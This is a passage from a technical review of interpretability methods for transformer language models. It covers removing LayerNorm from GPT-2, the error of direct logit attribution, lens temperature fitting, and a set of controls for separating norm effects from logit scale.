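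|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing normalization increases the loss by 0.01 to 0.07 nats relative to the controls. The post that announced the models gives larger increases on the filtered Pile, such as 0.086 for GPT-2 Small, apparently because it compares them with the original models instead. Heimersheim estimated that an increase of 0.05 nats is like shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 million to 93 million parameters, which is noticeable but leaves a working language model.

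The filtered results leave out one serious failure. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.5 for the control. Its median loss was normal, and three of the 10,000 sequences caused the whole difference. Their loss must have averaged about 426,000 nats per token to raise the overall average that far. The three texts contained characters, such as tabs and form feeds, in combinations that never occur in OpenWebText. The filter removes sequences with such tokens.

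Once the model failed on one of these texts, it also failed on the ordinary tokens that followed. In a piece of program code, the loss on the parentheses after "func init" was about 600,000. The original GPT-2 XL could not produce a loss this large because its final normalization fixes the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, which limits how far one token's logit can exceed another's. Without normalization, the logits have no upper limit, and a hidden state with an unusually large norm can make the model extremely confident in a wrong token.

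This breakdown is avoidable. Kanavalau and colleagues used their own method to remove all normalization from GPT-2 XL, and the resulting model had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile.

### Direct logit attribution against the direct effect

The central experiment compared two measures of what each attention head contributes to the logits. Baroni and colleagues ran 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile through GPT-2 Small and computed the DLA of all 144 heads. To measure the direct effect, they subtracted each head's output from the final state and recomputed the normalization. The normalized error is the average absolute difference between the two measures, divided by the average absolute direct effect.

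| Version of GPT-2 Small | Normalized error of DLA |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Fine-tuned control | 58% |
| Normalization removed | 0% |

The zero follows from the algebra. Without normalization, the logits are z = W h / σ̄ + b, so subtracting a component c from the final state lowers them by exactly W c / σ̄, which is also its DLA. This would be true even of a model with random weights. The zero is a check that the code is right and that only the final normalization separates the two measures.

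In such a model, the other conventions for dividing credit also give the same split, because the divisor never changes. For the two components that wrote (4, 0) and (0, 3), the split would be the same whether it was computed with the frozen scale, the gradient, the running sum in either order, or the removal of one vector.

The informative figures are therefore 49% and 58%. Rushing and Nanda's rescaling formula shows what they measure. With r = S/S′, the ratio of the normalization scale before and after removing a head, and z as the token's logit without b, it rearranges to

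DLA − direct effect = (r − 1) · (z − DLA)

The error is the relative change in scale multiplied by the other components' total contribution to the logit. It does not shrink in proportion to the head's own contribution, so a head that barely affects a token can have a very large relative error. An average over all 144 heads includes many such heads. The error may be smaller for the few strong heads that analysts usually pick out.

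### Raw logits and logit differences

The formula also shows why the choice of logits in the test matters. If part of the final state adds the same constant to every token's logit, a change of scale multiplies that constant along with the rest of z, even though the constant doesn't affect the softmax output. Suppose removing a head gives r = 1.01 and the head's DLA is 0.5 in each of the following cases.

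| What the analyst measures | Value before removal | Direct effect | Error relative to direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logit | 15 | 0.36 | 41% |
| Same logit, with a shared constant of −100 | −85 | 1.36 | 63% |
| Lead over a rival token | 2 | 0.49 | 3% |

It is unclear whether Baroni and colleagues centered the logits. Their post on the 2025 version describes the test in terms of "the final output logits" and mentions neither centering nor differences between tokens. The sample code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a post about the earlier GPT-2 Small model, loads the model with TransformerLens' centering of the unembedding switched off. If the later test did the same, some of the 49% may come from a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on any probability.

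In either case, the figure may not apply to logit differences such as "Mary" minus "John", where z is usually much smaller. The result shows that DLA can be a poor estimate of the direct effect on a single logit in an ordinary GPT-2, but not that published DLA values for logit differences are off by half. Repeating the test on logit differences would take little work, since the models are public.

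### Attribution patching

Removing normalization did not help with a related method, attribution patching. Activation patching replaces an internal state with its value from another prompt, and takes a separate run for each state. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements at once by multiplying the difference between each state's two values by the gradient of the output with respect to that state.

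Normalization seemed a likely source of error in these estimates, because the gradient through a LayerNorm is zero for any change along the current state. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from the name task, patching the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small. They added up the absolute errors at each layer and subtracted the total for the model without normalization from the total for the control. The average difference was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing normalization did not make the estimates more accurate.

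This is probably because a change in an early layer still passes through attention and MLPs, which also respond nonlinearly. The comparison covers only one task and one kind of patch, which replaces the whole residual stream at a position. Gradients are least reliable for such large changes, and normalization might matter more when patching the output of a single head. On the name task, though, a constant scale makes the calculation for the model's last step exact without making it easier to estimate how earlier components influence later ones.

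### First tokens and entropy neurons

In the original GPT-2 Medium, attention in layer 3 raises the norm of the first token from about 500 to 3,600. In the models without normalization, this norm stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, much like that of other tokens. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but the same change appeared in runs without that loss. Fine-tuning probably had to reduce the norm because a constant divisor, unlike LayerNorm, would pass a very long state to the next block at full length.

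Attention to the first token changed less. The first token received at least 30% of the attention in 55% of heads in the original GPT-2 Medium and in 45% of heads in the altered model. Most of this behavior therefore does not require an extreme norm.

Removing normalization disabled the entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the model without normalization, and replaced their activations with averages. The loss changed in the original, changed less in the control and did not change in the model without normalization. In that model, the neurons' output vectors still pointed mostly into the unembedding null space, and only the route through normalization was missing. This confirms that entropy neurons in GPT-2 act through the final normalization.

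The effect may be less important in bigger models. In the original GPT-2 XL, removing the top three entropy neurons had about a tenth of the effect it had in GPT-2 Small, and in the opposite direction.

### Overconfidence

Removing normalization made GPT-2 Medium more confident than its accuracy justified. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.034. The first version of the paper gives the original model's ECE as 0.0019, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.020. That value lies outside the interval, so it is almost certainly a typo for 0.019, which would mean the error rose by a factor of about 1.8 rather than 18.

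Baroni and colleagues describe all their altered models as significantly overconfident, but the evidence for GPT-2 XL is weak.

| Version of GPT-2 XL | Entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Normalization removed | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The altered XL model is slightly more confident than the original but less confident than the control. Fine-tuning alone can evidently make a model more confident, and it may also explain some of the drop in GPT-2 Medium.

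Losing the entropy neurons can't explain all of the altered model's behavior. Ablating the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by a little over 3%, whereas the altered model's entropy is 12% lower. In GPT-2 Small, ablating them in the control lowered its entropy to match the altered model's, but the control's loss was still about 0.06 nats lower. Baroni and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the overconfidence has further causes. It could also mean that the altered model makes worse predictions at the same level of confidence.

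Kanavalau and colleagues offer another explanation. Without a final normalization, training can lower the loss just by lengthening the final state. They prove that if the correct token has probability p and leads every other token by at least m logits, lengthening the state by a small fraction δ lowers the loss by at least about δ · (1 − p) · m. With p = 0.9 and m = 2, making the state 1% longer lowers the loss by at least about 0.002 nats. They call the resulting growth "logit chasing".

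In small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the logits grew rapidly once the final normalization was removed. A penalty that tied the scale to a fixed target mostly prevented this. The auxiliary loss used by Baroni and colleagues is zero whenever all positions have the same scale, however large, so it doesn't hold the scale at a fixed value.

Logit chasing is a plausible cause of the overconfidence, but the proof covers only tokens that the model ranks first. When the model is confidently wrong, the same gradient shortens the state, and on fresh text the lengthening and shortening should balance near a reasonable temperature. A normalized model can also sharpen its output by increasing the gain γ. Kanavalau and colleagues measured the size of the logits, not calibration. Baroni and colleagues still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question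 in their 2026 conference slides.

### Is the altered model a fair stand-in?

Exact DLA helps us understand the original GPT-2 only if the altered model computes its predictions in much the same way. Heimersheim says nobody knows whether findings transfer, but suggests they might. He also argues that because the model adapts so easily, the common practice of freezing the normalization scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour".

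The altered model's success with a constant scale is little evidence of how well DLA predicts the effect of removing a head from the original model. The original depends on its scales, since it fails completely if constants replace them without fine-tuning. DLA also freezes each token's actual scale, whereas the altered model uses one constant for all tokens.

The claims about normalization have become more modest. The first version of the 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The abstract of *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* says only that these models can perform comparably without it at inference. The second statement fits the evidence better, since a model that has learned to work without LayerNorm may have used it before.

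How well the altered model substitutes for the original depends on the question. For the name task, the patching results looked very similar in the original, the control and the altered model, which suggests that information about the names travels through similar layers and positions. For questions about confidence, the altered model is a poor substitute because its entropy neurons have no effect. Some differences come from fine-tuning rather than from the missing normalization, since the control also had weaker entropy neurons and a larger DLA error than the original. A direct test would rank the heads by direct effect in the original and altered models on the same prompts. If the rankings matched, an analyst could use the altered model's exact attributions as evidence about the original.

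Removing normalization also doesn't settle how to interpret early layers. A logit lens on the altered models divides every layer's state by the same constant, so the confidence of its predictions depends on the state's norm, as it does with a frozen scale.

### Newer and larger models

Kanavalau and colleagues provide the main independent check. They blend each LayerNorm with a fixed linear map and gradually shift the weight from the LayerNorm to the map in all layers together, rather than replacing one LayerNorm at a time. With all normalization removed, the losses on OpenWebText were 3.069, 2.772, 2.623 and 2.531 for GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL. These are close to the losses of Baroni and colleagues, so removing normalization does not depend on one delicate schedule.

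They recommend a version that keeps the final normalization, because it trains more reliably. That version loses the main benefit for DLA, since the final normalization causes the error.

They also removed RMSNorm, the variant in most current models, but only while training TinyStories models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch. Full removal raised the loss by 0.8–1.8%. They caution that they did not test the extreme activations found in large modern models. These could be a serious obstacle, because dividing by a constant does not limit a coordinate thousands of times larger than the median. Baroni and colleagues had started but not finished work on Pythia models when they announced the GPT-2 results, and in their slides they still ask whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL "(and Pythia)".

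*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) replaces normalization with the function tanh(αx), applied to each coordinate separately, and reports performance as good as or better than that of normalized transformers. These models have no normalization scale, but DLA would still not be exact in them. With α = 1, a component that adds 1 to a coordinate raises the output by 0.76 if the coordinate was at 0, but by only 0.03 if it was at 2.

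## Controls for norm and temperature

Scale distorts attributions, lens curves and ablations in different ways, so no single correction fixes all three. The table gives an eight-step procedure. "Inferred" marks steps, or parts of steps, that are based on the algebra or on experiments with other kinds of models. Most steps reuse activations from a single forward pass, and few claims need all eight.

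| Step | Distortion it removes | Distortion it leaves | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Confusing attribution, removal and readout | All numerical errors | None | Inferred |
| 2. State the normalization; center logits or use differences | Mismatched divisors, shared constants | A common factor on all logits | Two quick checks | Published |
| 3. Report direct effect, S/S′ and parallel share beside DLA | Credit for length, missed effects of scale | Erasure, self-repair | One extra readout per component | Published, except the share |
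| 4. Fit one temperature per layer | Average differences in sharpness | Wrong rankings, differences between positions | One fitted number per layer | Published for a text encoder, inferred for lenses |
| 5. Compare with norm-matched and shuffled vectors | Effects that any vector of that length has | Dependence on how one draws the vectors | Hundreds of readouts | Published for steering, inferred for readouts |
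| 6. Average over orders or leave one out | Credit that depends on order | Unnatural partial sums, or totals that don't add up | From one readout per component to thousands | Leave-one-out published, averaging inferred |
| 7. Separate the first token; test for null-space writing | Distorted averages, hidden temperature changes | Other outlier tokens, choice of cutoff | One matrix decomposition | Published, except deletion before normalization |
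| 8. Repeat with a second lens and an intervention | Errors of one lens, information the model doesn't use | Errors that both lenses share | Fitting a lens, rerunning the model | Published |

### The question and the convention

How to test whether an attention head "matters" for an answer depends on what "matters" means. If it means that the head's output contributes to the answer's logit in one forward pass, DLA gives the exact amount. If it means that the model would answer worse without the head, the analyst has to remove the head and recompute the scale. If it means that the answer is present in the residual stream after the head's layer, the analyst has to use a lens.

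The analyst should then state whether the lens divides by the scale of the state being read, divides by the scale of the final state, or does not divide at all. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives a lens formula without normalization, so readers can't be sure whether the code normalized the state.

Two checks catch most mistakes in the code. The first is that the lens should reproduce the model's real output at the last layer, which *Semantic Gravity Wells* verifies for every prompt. This check reveals a missing or doubled normalization, but it misses a lens that divides every layer by the final layer's scale instead of recomputing the scale at each layer, because both methods give the same result at the last layer. The second check catches that error by doubling the length of an early state and repeating the readout. The logits stay the same only if the code recomputes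 the scale.

Second, the contributions of all components should add up to the total. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the summed contributions to a direction associated with refusing requests were 3.05 times the amount actually in the residual stream. OLMo 3 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream, but the decomposition used the raw outputs. Applying each block's normalization brought the ratio to 0.9999 and raised the MLPs' share from 0.23 to 0.38. The original check missed the error because it only required a ratio of at least 0.90, and the revised check also rejects ratios above 1.10.

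Logit differences remove shared constants, but an analyst who reports probabilities still has to choose whether to normalize over the full vocabulary or only the answer options. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* computes expected calibration error (ECE) both ways. For its large effects, the two versions of ECE differed by at most about 0.05. The sign of one small effect depended on the choice, so the study makes no claim based on it.

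### The direct effect beside DLA

For each component, the analyst reports the DLA, the direct effect, the ratio S/S′ of the scale before and after removal, and the share f of the final state's length that the component supplies. The analyst can compute all four from the stored final state without rerunning the model. The ratio measures how much removing the component rescales the other contributions. The part of the DLA that reflects length alone is f times the logit (or the logit difference).

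Published averages are a poor substitute for measuring the heads being studied. For example, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports a 49% error for GPT-2 Small, with a 95% confidence interval of 30–66%. The direct effect also has clearer units than an unnormalized projection because, as *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* points out, it is a difference between two sets of normalized logits.

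The direct effect still doesn't capture erasure or self-repair, so the analyst should also ablate the component during the forward pass, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it frozen. In GPT-2 Small, the backup heads become more important when the main heads are missing. Gong and colleagues found that 81% of this increase remained when they froze the scale in every LayerNorm, so rescaling accounted for about a fifth of it.

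### One temperature per layer

A curve of lens probabilities over depth mixes changes in ranking with changes in sharpness. To remove the average change in sharpness, the analyst runs held-out text through the model and records the lens logits z_ℓ at each layer and the final distribution p. For each layer, one then chooses the inverse temperature β_ℓ = 1/T_ℓ that minimizes

L(β_ℓ) = average over positions of KL(p ‖ softmax(β_ℓ z_ℓ))

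The factor β_ℓ has to come after the normalization, which would otherwise divide it out. In a model with LayerNorm, it should also multiply the constant b, so that the ranking of tokens stays the same. The texts used for fitting should differ from those used to produce the published curves.

A one-dimensional search can compute the fit because the loss is smooth and convex. Mattei and Loureiro prove this for labeled data, and also prove that the second derivative of the loss is the average variance of the logits. The loss is linear in the target, so the proof also holds when the target is the final distribution.

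The fitted temperature must be 1 at the last layer, but it may go to infinity at an early layer. At β = 0, which corresponds to infinite temperature, the slope of L is the plain average of the lens logits minus their average weighted by the final distribution p. If p doesn't favor tokens with high lens logits, the slope is not negative, and the best choice is β = 0, which ignores the lens.

Suppose the final state has logits 2, 1 and 0. If the lens gives 1, 0.5 and 0, the KL divergence is 0.06 nats, and a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to zero. If the lens gives 0, 1 and 2, the best temperature is infinite, which makes the lens distribution uniform and still leaves a divergence of 0.27 nats. A fitted temperature therefore reflects how reliable the lens is as well as the scale of its logits.

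The analyst should plot entropy, KL divergence and the answer's probability before and after fitting the temperature, alongside the answer's median rank. If a jump in probability disappears after fitting while the median rank stays level, the jump came from scale. If the jump remains and the rank improves at the same layer, the ordering of the tokens changed too. Ranks are also biased toward common tokens, so the comparison works best between answers of similar frequency.

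The closest published test of this method is in *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), which uses a 28-layer text encoder that chooses among named options. Khan and Tiwari attached the encoder's output head to its earlier layers. Skipping the last six layers changed only 0.9% of decisions on questions like those in training, but it raised ECE on the synthetic test sets from 5.9% to 39.2%. Fitting a single temperature to the full model's output, without labels, lowered ECE to 3.6%. Skipping 12 layers changed 44% of decisions, and ECE was still 28.4% after fitting a temperature.

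The method also copies the full model's mistakes. On public benchmark questions, the full model was overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.0%. The version without the last six layers had an ECE of 7.5% before fitting and 11.3% afterwards, because matching the full model made it more confident. A claim about calibration therefore needs labels from the task in question, unlike a claim about when the lens comes to resemble the output.

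One temperature per layer can't correct for differences between positions in that layer. Fitting separate temperatures for, say, answer positions and ordinary text would show how large those differences are.

### Vectors of equal length

A long vector can change the logits considerably even if its direction is random, so a component's direct logit attribution (DLA) can be compared with that of random vectors of the same length. This comparison requires no sampling. If a vector has the same length as the component's output c and a random direction in d dimensions, its dot product with the token's vector w has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ‖w‖ · ‖c‖ / √d. The component's DLA is ‖w‖ · ‖c‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between c and w, so it is √d · cos θ standard deviations from zero. In GPT-2 Small, where d = 768, a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to 2.8 standard deviations.

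For the direct effect, matching the length is not enough. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the final state, so subtracting it usually lengthens the state, whereas subtracting a real head's output often shortens it. A fairer control keeps the component's part along the state and randomizes the rest:

r = f · h_L + u

Here u is a random vector perpendicular to h_L, with the same length as the perpendicular part of c. Subtracting r changes the normalization scale exactly as much as subtracting c does, so any difference between their effects comes from direction.

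Researchers already use norm-matched controls when they steer models by adding vectors to the residual stream. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the length of the added vector to a fixed fraction of the stream's norm and requires that random directions fail to produce the same effect. Reblitz-Richardson's results show why such controls are needed. In an earlier experiment, adding a "harmfulness" direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flipped 23% of its replies between complying and refusing, but in a later test at matched norms, it flipped none. Among replies that had been near the boundary between the two, the 95th-percentile flip rate for random directions was 61% at the same length and 83% at twice that length.

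Random directions that treat all dimensions equally are unrealistic controls, because real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Drawing random vectors with the same covariance as the activations corrects this, but can fail when one dimension accounts for most of the variance. In a Qwen model, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all such vectors pointed the same way and looked as meaningful as the direction under study. Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first.

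Shuffling tests whether a component responds to the prompt. The analyst replaces the component's output with the one it produces on another prompt, rescaled to the original norm, and recomputes the attribution. The score barely changes for a head that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, such as the one that always promoted " bottom".

A control group can also match the size of the contribution. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks heads by how much they promote an answer when they read the relevant passage rather than the rest of the text. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero, while ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the lowest-ranked heads also had little effect, although they contribute strongly to the answer's logit from other parts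 of the text, so the size of a head's contribution doesn't explain the drop.

### Order, outlier tokens and the null space

In a running sum, each component's credit depends on the order in which the components are added. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence and keeps the total correct. For the two components that wrote (4, 0) and (0, 3), the averages over both orders are 4.67 and −3.82, which add up to the actual lead of 0.85. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. With many components, one samples a few hundred random orders instead of using all of them.

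Random orders produce partial sums that never occur in the model, such as a late MLP's output without the token's embedding. For a claim about the sequence of layers, it makes more sense to keep that sequence and shuffle only the heads within each layer. Leave-one-out, which is the direct effect of removal, avoids unnatural sums almost entirely. But its credits of 5.09 and −3.39 add up to twice the lead, so they aren't shares of it.

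The first token needs a separate curve, and so does any other token whose norm is extreme, for example more than five times the median.

The null-space test looks for components that change the temperature without promoting any token. The analyst folds the gain into the unembedding and subtracts the average row from every row, so that directions raising all logits equally also count as null. A singular value decomposition then gives the k directions with the smallest effect on the logits. The analyst measures what share of a component's squared length lies in these directions. For a random vector, this share would be k/d, or 1.6% for 12 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons have much larger shares.

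Deleting the null-space component of the centered state before normalization and recomputing the logits measures its effect on confidence. The ranking should hardly change, but the entropy may. When the singular values of the unembedding matrix decline gradually, the cutoff k is a matter of judgment, so the result should hold for more than one value of k.

### A second lens and an intervention

A second lens can reveal errors that changing the temperature cannot correct. Some of these errors arise because layers store concepts along different directions, a problem that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also describes.

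*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used the logit lens to find that predictions of rare tokens settle later than those of common ones. With tuned lenses, rare tokens still settled later in all five Pythia models, and the gap was 0.73 to 1.25 times as large as with the logit lens. Both lenses use the same unembedding and final LayerNorm bias, so both could favor common tokens.

The data for the second lens should be separate from the test data. Chlenski and colleagues fitted a tuned lens on one set of questions and tested it on 100 others. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, because sentences from the same prompt are not independent.

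The Jacobian lens provides a more distinct second check because it measures influence rather than fitting the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cautions that an average of many Jacobians may not behave like any one of them. If the two lenses disagree, researchers need an intervention to determine which is right.

The layer of the intervention also affects the result. Reblitz-Richardson compared how readily refusals changed in a Llama model and an OLMo model when harmful content was added or removed internally. The models differed by 1.03 on a measure of asymmetry with the intervention at layer 16, but by only 0.26 at layer 12, because Llama's refusal decision was already settled by layer 16. The same layer number can fall before the decision in one model and after it in another, so testing a range of layers is safer than testing one.

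### Two designs that separate norm from logit scale

Two studies outside the lens literature addressed the same confound by varying the two quantities separately. The first is about grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalizes only thousands of steps later. A larger weight norm lengthens this delay but also produces larger logits.

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) separates the effects of weight norm and logit scale in small two-layer networks. Truong trained the networks on addition modulo 59 or 97, with 40% of all number pairs as training data and 12 random seeds per setting. After each training step, Truong rescaled the weights to a fixed total norm. Dividing the logits by a separate temperature before computing the loss made it possible to change the logit scale without changing the norm.

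For modulus 59, raising the norm by 15% increased the median time to generalization from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 at the higher norm reduced it to 3,450. Setting the temperature to restore the original logit scale instead removed 83% of the added delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. The time needed to fit the training data changed by at most 50 steps, so the higher temperature did not simply speed up all learning.

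The design is limited because, with a squared-error loss, the target fixes the size of the outputs, so the temperature barely changes the logit scale. Truong also measured that scale at the moment of generalization, a point that depends on the outcome. In a transformer without LayerNorm, a higher temperature again shortened the delay, by a factor of 4.7. But the measured logit scale was 208 at the original norm and 165 at the raised norm, where the delay was 13 times as long. The transformer results therefore show that temperature affects the delay, but they don't show that logit scale explains the effect of the norm.

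By inference, an analyst can adapt the design to a lens. After adding a component's output to a state, the analyst chooses a temperature that restores the logits' previous standard deviation. Any remaining change in the probabilities comes from a change in the relative logits.

The second study, Cacioli's *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), compares two measures of a classifier's confidence. Cacioli trained predictive coding networks, which adjust their internal activations to reduce prediction errors, to classify images. The first measure, an "energy probe", fixes the network's output to each of the ten classes in turn, lets the network settle, and compares the remaining errors. The second is the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities. Cacioli tested whether the probe separates right from wrong answers as well as the gap does.

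For networks trained on cross-entropy, the softmax gap had an AUROC of 0.841 and the probe had an AUROC of 0.761. These networks had an average logit norm of 11.5, compared with 0.78 for networks trained on squared error. Dividing their logits by about 15 matched the two norms and lowered the softmax gap's AUROC to 0.789, removing 66% of the difference between the two measures.

The 66% reduction does not establish that 66% of the softmax's advantage was an artifact, because flattening can discard useful information along with the scale. At a high temperature T, the gap between the top two of ten probabilities is approximately (z₁ − z₂) / (10T). The gap's ranking of images then depends only on the top two logits, whereas at T = 1 the other eight also affect it. The percentage also depends on the chosen norm. A temperature of 5 would have removed 45% of the difference, and a temperature of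 30 would have removed 71%. Cacioli calls the split an empirical approximation. The temperature test was not part of the preregistered plan, and the evidence comes from ten seeds of one small network on 1,280 images.

For lenses, the study suggests reporting results at a range of temperatures as well as at the matched one. It also shows that a shared temperature can change AUROC when there are more than two options, so scale could still explain a change in AUROC between layers.

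### "The model commits at layer 20"

Suppose an analyst tests a 32-layer model on 500 prompts, each with two candidate names, and reports that the model "commits at layer 20". The numbers in this example are made up.

"Commits" could refer to confidence or to the choice itself. The analyst chooses a testable meaning, that from layer 20 on, the state at the last position determines which name the model will give. The model uses RMSNorm, and the lens recomputes the scale at each layer. The lead is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. The table shows the median lead and the corresponding probability, before and after fitting one temperature per layer.

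| Layer | Lead | Probability before | Fitted T | Probability after | Correct name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.52 | 58% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 93% |
| 19 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 95% |
| 20 | 2.40 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 95% |
| 32 | 2.60 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 96% |

The jump from 0.69 to 0.92 at layer 20 almost disappears after fitting. For a prompt with the median lead, fitting lowers the entropy at layer 19 from 0.62 to 0.31 nats, close to layer 20's 0.29, and the KL divergence from the final output from 0.18 to less than 0.01. The share of prompts on which the correct name is ahead rises most between layers 12 and 16, from 58% to 93%.

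Directions in the unembedding's null space hold 87% of the state's squared length at layer 19 but only 8% at layer 20, because layer 20's MLP erased a long vector that the unembedding ignores. The null-space test deletes these directions before the normalization, which gives leads of 2.2 at layer 19 and 2.5 at layer 20. Most of the jump between the two layers was therefore a change of scale.

That MLP has a DLA of 0.0 on the lead and a parallel share of zero. Removing its output from the final state would restore the long vector, with S/S′ = 0.62, and reduce the lead from 2.6 to 1.6, so its direct effect is 1.0. Random vectors with the same effect on the scale also average 1.0, so the MLP's direction does not favor the correct name. A running sum would have attributed 1.6 to the layer, compared with 1.0 for leave-one-out. The first token is not involved, because all readouts come from the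 last position.

A tuned lens puts the correct name ahead on 93% of prompts by layer 15. The analyst also replaces the last position's state with the state from a prompt whose answer is the other name. This changes the model's answer to the other name on 14% of prompts at layer 12, 90% at layer 16 and 95% at layer 20. The analyst therefore revises the claim to say that the last position determines the name on about 90% of prompts by layer 16, and that layer 20 mainly raises confidence.

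Many claims need fewer controls than this one.

| Claim | Controls it needs |
|---|---|
| Head A contributed more than head B to this logit difference | One shared scale, contributions that add up |
| The answer would suffer without this head | Direct effect with S/S′, ablation with the scale free and frozen |
| This direction has a special effect | Norm-matched random vectors, shuffled outputs |
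| This layer deserves most of the credit | Average over orders or leave-one-out |
| The model becomes confident at this layer | Temperature per layer, ranks, null-space test |
| The answer is present at this layer | Ranks, second lens, swapped states |
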